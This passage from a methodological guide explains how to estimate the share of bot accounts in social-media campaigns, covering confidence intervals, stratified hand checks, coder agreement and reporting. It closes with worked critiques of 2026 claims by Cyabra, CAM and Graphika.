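Sampling error does matter for hand checks, because people can examine only a few hundred accounts. The simple formula used above works poorly when the sample is small or the fraction is close to 0 or 100 percent. For the check mentioned earlier, which confirmed 13 of 15 flagged accounts, the formula gives an interval of 69 to 104 percent, but a share above 100 percent is impossible.

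The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If reviewers check n accounts and find that a fraction f are bots, it is

[f + z²/2n ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 13 of 15 it gives 62 to 96 percent. For the 5 bots that Gallwitz and Kreil found among 121 flagged accounts in the vaccine data, it gives 1.8 to 9.3 percent.

A check that finds no bots also leaves some uncertainty. If a fraction p of all accounts are bots, the chance of drawing n accounts at random without a single bot is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. A clean check of 500 accounts therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than 0.6 percent are bots. (The Wilson interval gives 0.8 percent, because it allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.)

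In the mask debate, He and colleagues found no bots among 500 random users, but the share of recognisable bots could still have been as high as 0.6 percent. In a discussion with a million participants, that would amount to 6,000 bots.

### A campaign worked from start to finish

In a hypothetical campaign, 100,000 accounts use a protest hashtag. By the time the researcher looks them up, X has suspended 2,000 of them, and another 6,000 come back as "not found". The tool scores the remaining 92,000 and flags 10 percent, or 9,200. Reviewers then check random samples of 500 flagged and 1,000 unflagged accounts.

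| Group | Accounts | Checked | Bots found | Fraction of bots (95% interval) | Estimated bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,200 | 500 | 300 | 60% (55.6–64.2%) | 5,520 |
| Unflagged | 82,800 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% (3.8–6.5%) | 4,140 |
| Gone | 8,000 | 0 | none checked | unknown | 0 to 8,000 |

Adding the first two groups gives 9,660 bots among 92,000 scored accounts, or 10.5 percent. In terms of shares, the sum is

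0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105

The tool's raw bot share of 10 percent was almost right, but only because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. It flagged 3,680 humans as bots and missed 4,140 bots.

The sampling error of the 10.5 percent combines the errors of the two checks. Each check contributes its variance, f(1 − f)/n, multiplied by the square of its group's share of the scored accounts:

standard error = √(0.10² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 500 + 0.90² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0066

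Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from 9.2 to 11.8 percent. Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from the unflagged accounts, even though reviewers checked twice as many of them as flagged accounts. Each bot found among the unflagged accounts represents 83 accounts, compared with 18 for each bot found among the flagged ones.

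The next step is to add back the 8,000 missing accounts. If none of them were bots, the bot share among all participants would be 9,660 ÷ 100,000, or 9.7 percent. If all of them were, it would be 17,660 ÷ 100,000, or 17.7 percent. These are the worst-case bounds from the previous section.

To include sampling error, the researcher starts from the ends of the interval for the scored accounts, 8,474 and 10,846 bots. Leaving the lower number unchanged and adding 8,000 missing bots to the higher one gives a range of 8.5 to 18.8 percent.

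The most cautious estimate counts only the bots among the flagged accounts. At the precision that reviewers measured, this gives 5,520 ÷ 100,000, or 5.5 percent. At the lower end of the Wilson interval for precision, this floor drops to 5.1 percent.

The range runs from 8.5 to 18.8 percent, and 8 of those 10 points come from the missing accounts, so another thousand hand checks would hardly narrow it. Saved posts would help much more. If the researcher had stored them and reviewers had found that 30 percent of the missing accounts were bots, the estimate for all participants would be 12.1 percent.

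### Drawing the checking sample

The campaign above used two strata, meaning groups that the researcher samples separately. Scores are a good basis for strata because they show roughly where the bots are. Wu and Resnick suggest two ways of dividing the checks: take equal numbers from every part of the score range, or use Neyman allocation. The second method makes each stratum's sample proportional to

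number of accounts in the stratum × √(f(1 − f))

where f is the fraction of bots the researcher expects to find there, perhaps from a pilot check of 100 accounts. Large strata and strata with a mixture of bots and humans get more checks. For the invented campaign, the formula assigns 300 checks to the flagged accounts and 1,200 to the unflagged ones.

| How the 1,500 checks are divided | Margin of error |
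|---|---|
| At random from all scored accounts | ±1.6 points |
| 750 flagged, 750 unflagged | ±1.4 points |
| 500 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | ±1.3 points |
| 300 flagged, 1,200 unflagged | ±1.2 points |

The gain from the perfect division is small, so an approximate one will do. Splitting the unflagged accounts into two strata may help more, since missed bots are likely to have scores just below the threshold. If the 8,280 highest-scoring unflagged accounts were 30 percent bots and the rest about 2 percent, this split would reduce the margin of error to about 1.1 percentage points.

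Stratified sampling also keeps the threshold and score drift from biasing the estimate. The 10.5 percent estimate is correct on average wherever the researcher sets the threshold, because reviewers check accounts on both sides of it. A poor threshold only makes the interval wider. Drift has no effect either, provided the researcher scores every account once, saves the scores and draws the sample from that list. The floor of 5.5 percent, by contrast, depends on the threshold.

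The sample should have separate strata for each language because detectors are less accurate in some languages than in others. If a third of the accounts in the campaign post in English and the rest in the local language, a random sample of about 1,000 unflagged accounts would include about 330 English ones, which is enough to estimate how many English-language bots the tool missed. If only 2 percent posted in English, the sample would include about 20, and the researcher would have to draw extra English accounts and weight them down afterwards.

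The researcher should draw the whole sample before anyone looks at an account. If a selected account disappears, replacing it with one that still exists would exclude the kind of account that platforms remove. It is better to save every selected profile and its posts on the day of the draw.

### Coding the sample

Two people should label each account without seeing its score or each other's answers. When that is too expensive, a second coder can check part of the sample. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) used this design to estimate how much of the content on six platforms was false or misleading. Junior fact-checkers labelled about 3,000 posts in each of four languages. Senior fact-checkers independently labelled a random fifth of them, then discussed disagreements with the junior fact-checkers and agreed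 on a final label. The team had to drop a few posts that vanished before the senior fact-checkers could see them.

The percentage of accounts on which two coders agree is misleading when bots are rare. Suppose each coder labels 50 of the 1,000 unflagged accounts as bots, but only 30 accounts get that label from both. The coders still agree on 96 percent of all the unflagged accounts, because most are obviously human. Among the 500 flagged accounts, each coder labels 300 as bots, and 270 get that label from both. Agreement there is lower, at 88 percent, even though the coders agree much more often on which accounts are bots.

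| | Unflagged accounts | Flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 96% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on bots | 60% | 90% |

The order reverses for kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and for the last row. Agreement on bots is twice the number of accounts that both coders called bots, divided by the total number of bot labels they gave. Researchers should report agreement for each stratum, since the unflagged accounts contribute most of the sampling error and coders are likely to disagree about them.

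Coders also need an "undecided" option. Without one, they have to guess about quiet accounts, and their guesses look like findings in the data. But leaving undecided accounts out, as Varol and colleagues did, assumes that they contain the same fraction of bots as the others in their stratum. It is safer to calculate the share twice, once counting the undecided accounts as human and once counting them as bots. If the 1,000 unflagged accounts included 50 bots and 40 undecided cases, the bot share among scored accounts would be 10.5 percent by the first calculation and 14.1 percent by the second, a difference larger than the whole sampling interval.

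Agreement between coders doesn't prove that they are right. Both may mistake a well-written automated account for a person, and this counts as agreement when kappa is calculated. If coders recognise a fraction h of the bots they see and never mistake a human for a bot, the true share is the measured share divided by h. A measured share of 10.5 percent would mean a true share of 13.1 percent if coders recognised four-fifths of the bots, and 21 percent if they recognised half.

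Nobody knows h for a new campaign. A researcher could mix some known bots into the sample, but these would probably be openly automated or already caught, and so easier to recognise than the campaign's unknown bots. Researchers should therefore describe the result as a share of recognisable bots and show what the bot share would be at a few values of h.

Coders can also mistake humans for bots. Because the unflagged group is so large, mislabeling 1 percent of the humans in it would add about 800 nonexistent bots to the estimate and almost a percentage point to the share.

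### Carrying the errors into the share

The standard error calculated for the invented campaign already includes the uncertainty about the tool's mistakes, because the estimate comes directly from hand checks in each stratum. A researcher who instead uses the Rogan-Gladen correction, with a separately measured sensitivity and specificity, has to carry the uncertainty of those two numbers into the result. The bootstrap does this by imitating repeated sampling:

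1. Draw a new set of accounts from the campaign data, with replacement, so that some accounts appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the hand-labelled bots and, separately, with the hand-labelled humans.
3. Recalculate the flagged share, the sensitivity, the specificity and the corrected bot share.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

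Einwiller and colleagues resampled their hand-labelled examples in this way when they corrected the output of their automated judges of authoritarian views. They estimated that 20 percent of one language model's answers were authoritarian, with an interval of 8.5 to 42.2 percent. For three other models, the interval reached 100 percent. Treating the judges' error rates as exact would have narrowed these intervals, but only by ignoring the uncertainty in those rates.

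A bootstrap is also the easiest way to get an interval for the share of posts. A few accounts may write thousands of posts each, so the result can depend heavily on whether one of them is in the sample.

A researcher can also calculate the interval with Bayesian methods, describing each unknown fraction with a probability distribution and updating it with the hand checks. If the researcher starts by treating every value as equally plausible, finding 300 bots in 500 flagged accounts gives a beta distribution with parameters 301 and 201, and finding 50 in 1,000 unflagged accounts gives one with parameters 51 and 951. A computer repeatedly draws a fraction from each distribution and combines the two as before. For the invented campaign, this gives an interval of about 9.3 to 11.9 percent, almost the same as the earlier one.

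The Bayesian approach becomes more useful when there are no data on some quantities. A researcher could assign a prior distribution to the bot share among the missing accounts, perhaps centred on 30 percent, and do the same for h. The final interval would then account for uncertainty about both, but it would partly reflect the researcher's opinion. Readers need to see the chosen distributions and how the interval changes under different ones.

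Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the uncertainty that comes from the choice of search terms, which bot studies rarely consider. They had used about 100 keywords in each language. They drew new lists from these keywords with replacement, drew posts from those each list had found, and recalculated the share of misleading content 250,000 times. To simulate labelling errors, they calculated how often senior review changed a junior coder's label in the double-coded posts, then changed labels at the same rates in the posts that only a junior coder had seen. A final simulation combined the two procedures.

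| | French | Polish | Slovak | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 17.5% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| Estimate after correcting labels | 19.7% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Width of the interval, sampling error only | 3.4 points | 2.2 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Width, labelling error only | 1.7 points | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Width, keywords and posts resampled | 7.3 points | 4.9 points | 12.2 points | 3.9 points |
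| Width, combined | 6.4 points | 5.2 points | 10.8 points | 4.0 points |

Labelling errors mainly changed the estimate, and the choice of keywords mainly widened the interval. In French, the corrected estimate is 19.7 percent, above the original interval's upper limit of 19.3 percent. In Slovak, the combined interval runs from 5.5 to 16.3 percent, almost five times as wide as the original.

A bot study could copy most of this by resampling hashtags instead of keywords and accounts instead of posts. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest a simpler check, which is to remove one search term at a time and see whether the share changes much. Neither method accounts for hashtags that nobody thought to include.

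A bot study that uses this method should avoid treating its labelling error rates as exact. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated theirs once and then held them fixed, although they had only about 600 double-coded posts per language, or roughly 100 per platform. Their interval for labelling error in Polish Facebook posts runs from 9.0 to 9.0 percent, because there was nothing in the double-coded posts for the simulation to vary. It would usually help to also resample those posts, as Einwiller and colleagues did with theirs.

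A bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty when the sample contains no positive cases, because every resample also contains none. The fact-checkers found no misleading Polish posts on LinkedIn, so the bootstrap interval was 0 to 0 percent. The Wilson interval of 0 to 1.1 percent is the one to report.

### What to report

Readers need enough information to tell what the share refers to and how wrong it might be. The table shows one way to present this for the invented campaign, including some additional invented details that the calculation didn't need.

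| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 accounts that posted the hashtag from 1 to 7 June |
| Definition | Accounts whose posts are produced mainly by software, whether or not they are labelled as bots |
| Collection | Filtered stream, 1 to 7 June |
| Lookup and scoring | 20 June, tool version 2.1 |
| Threshold range | 14% flagged at 0.6, 10% at 0.7, 6% at 0.8; main result uses 0.7 |
| Error rates | 60% of 500 flagged and 5% of 1,000 unflagged accounts were bots; sensitivity 57%, specificity 96% |
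| Missing accounts | 2,000 suspended, 6,000 not found |
| Share of accounts | 10.5% of scored accounts (9.2–11.8%); 9.7–17.7% of all accounts |
| Share of posts | 24% of posts by scored accounts |

The tool version matters because Botometer's scores changed so much between versions that the same threshold means different things in each. The dates of data collection and scoring show how much time passed in which accounts could disappear before being scored. Reporting the share of accounts alongside the share of posts prevents readers from mistaking one for the other.

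The study's summary might read: "We estimate that 10.5 percent of the accounts we could still score were bots that trained reviewers could recognise (95 percent interval 9.2 to 11.8). Because 8,000 of the 100,000 participants had disappeared, the share of all participants could be between 8.5 and 18.8 percent." A journalist with less space could write that about one in ten of the surviving accounts were bots. "At least 10 percent were bots" would be wrong, because the range for all participants starts at 8.5 percent.

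### The Georgia governor's race

Three widely reported claims from autumn 2026 show how such a list helps. The first comes from Cyabra, a company that analyses online manipulation. It found that as many as one in four replies on X about Georgia's race for governor came from accounts it classed as inauthentic. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported the finding the day before the November midterm elections.

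The figure is a share of replies rather than accounts, so it is not a bot share. If inauthentic accounts replied five times as often as others, they could write a quarter of the replies while making up only 6 percent of the accounts. "As many as" also indicates a peak, and the period is loosely defined as one "including debate week". The headline's question was how often a bot was writing the comments, but a person can also write them from an inauthentic account.

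Cyabra also disclosed some of its evidence of coordination. Hundreds of accounts showed signs of it, some posting within seconds of one another, and they attacked both candidates. WSB-TV reported that the company had not established who ran the accounts or whether they were in the United States. The timing is better evidence of coordination than a score for each account would be, but it applies to hundreds of accounts and may not cover all those behind the one in four replies.

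Cyabra's other figures show how much the denominator matters. Its *How Fake Results Outran the Count on Election Day* places the coordinated accounts mainly in the replies to candidates' accounts, so their share of replies is probably higher than their share of the whole conversation. *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Cyabra attributed 18.7 percent of Election Day posts about five races to inauthentic accounts. Cyabra's *Midterms 2022 Overview* put inauthentic activity at 6 to 9 percent in Georgia's Senate race and 1 to 3 percent nationally. These figures do not show that the problem in Georgia tripled, because the 2022 figure covers tweets about a different race and the 2026 figure covers replies at their worst.

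### Mario Nawfal's audience

The second claim is a share of accounts. *Around 40% of X Accounts Amplifying News Aggregator Mario Nawfal's Most-Shared Posts* (Roytman Dratwa, 2026) summarises a study by the Combat Antisemitism Movement (CAM), an advocacy group. Nawfal runs a news account on X with nearly four million followers. CAM examined 10,015 accounts that had amplified 230 of his most-shared posts between 29 August and 12 October 2026, and its model classified 4,054 of them (40.5 percent) as likely bots or fake profiles.

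CAM disclosed the population, the dates, the version of the model (1.4.0) and the kinds of signal it uses (32 in all). The Jerusalem Post's *CAM study shows bot-like activity in Mario Nawfal's audience* adds that the data came from X's official API and that the model ignores what an account's posts are about. A single sign of human behaviour, such as a daily gap for sleep, is enough to clear a borderline account. These precautions are sensible for a group with a strong interest in the result, because they make it harder for political disagreement to influence the scores.

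If the accounts were a random sample of everyone who amplified the posts, the sampling interval would be 39.5 to 41.4 percent. The important uncertainty is how many of the 4,054 flagged accounts are bots. The signals include usernames that end in digits, which Gallwitz and Kreil consider an ordinary human habit. CAM's summary also switches between "bot-like signals", "likely bots or fake profiles" and "inauthentic", which are different claims. Reviewing a random sample of 500 flagged accounts would show how far the strongest claim is justified. If reviewers confirmed 60 percent of the sample as bots, the minimum bot share would be 24 percent.

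The 40.5 percent applies to people who repeatedly or occasionally amplified popular posts, not to Nawfal's audience as a whole. The Jerusalem Post's *Bot networks systematically amplify anti-Israel social media content, study says* reports that in a second CAM study, the same model flagged 24.3 percent of 10,709 accounts around the profile @Wallface. The share was 27.2 percent among the newest followers, 23.7 percent among those who reposted, 13.9 percent among commenters and 8 percent among those who quoted a post. The overall figure therefore depends on how many accounts of each kind CAM included.

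In that study, CAM counted accounts that scored at least 75 out of 100 as bots and presented the cutoff as understating the share. It does so only if the bots the model missed outnumber the humans it wrongly flagged.

### The bots that Yandex supposedly silenced

The third case checks other people's claims. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Users on X soon claimed that accounts supporting the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK had stopped posting, which would mean that many of them were run from Russia. The six most popular posts making this claim had 6.3 million views in total.

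Graphika, a company that maps online communities, tested the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. It found that the most cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network, which comes mostly from the program that indexes web pages for its search engine. The chart contained no information about social media accounts. Another chart, which a Czech member of the European Parliament had posted, showed activity around the AfD falling by as much as 56 percent but named neither a platform nor a source.

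Graphika then published its own counts. In the AfD-related communities it follows, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. The number of posts fell by 4 percent, but over the previous 11 weeks the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent.

A standard significance test could have given the opposite impression, because it would have treated each post as an independent event. Under that assumption, a drop of 1,675 posts is almost six standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. But one news story can prompt thousands of posts, so the community's own past variation is a much better guide to what counts as unusual. Likewise, a weekly change in a campaign's bot share means little until the researcher knows how much the share normally moves.

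Graphika's counts are strong evidence against a collapse, but they don't measure how many of the accounts were automated or run from Russia. A few dozen accounts could have stopped posting without causing a drop that stood out from the usual variation. Graphika saw clearer declines in Russian-speaking communities, though an outage at a large Russian internet company might also have kept ordinary people offline.
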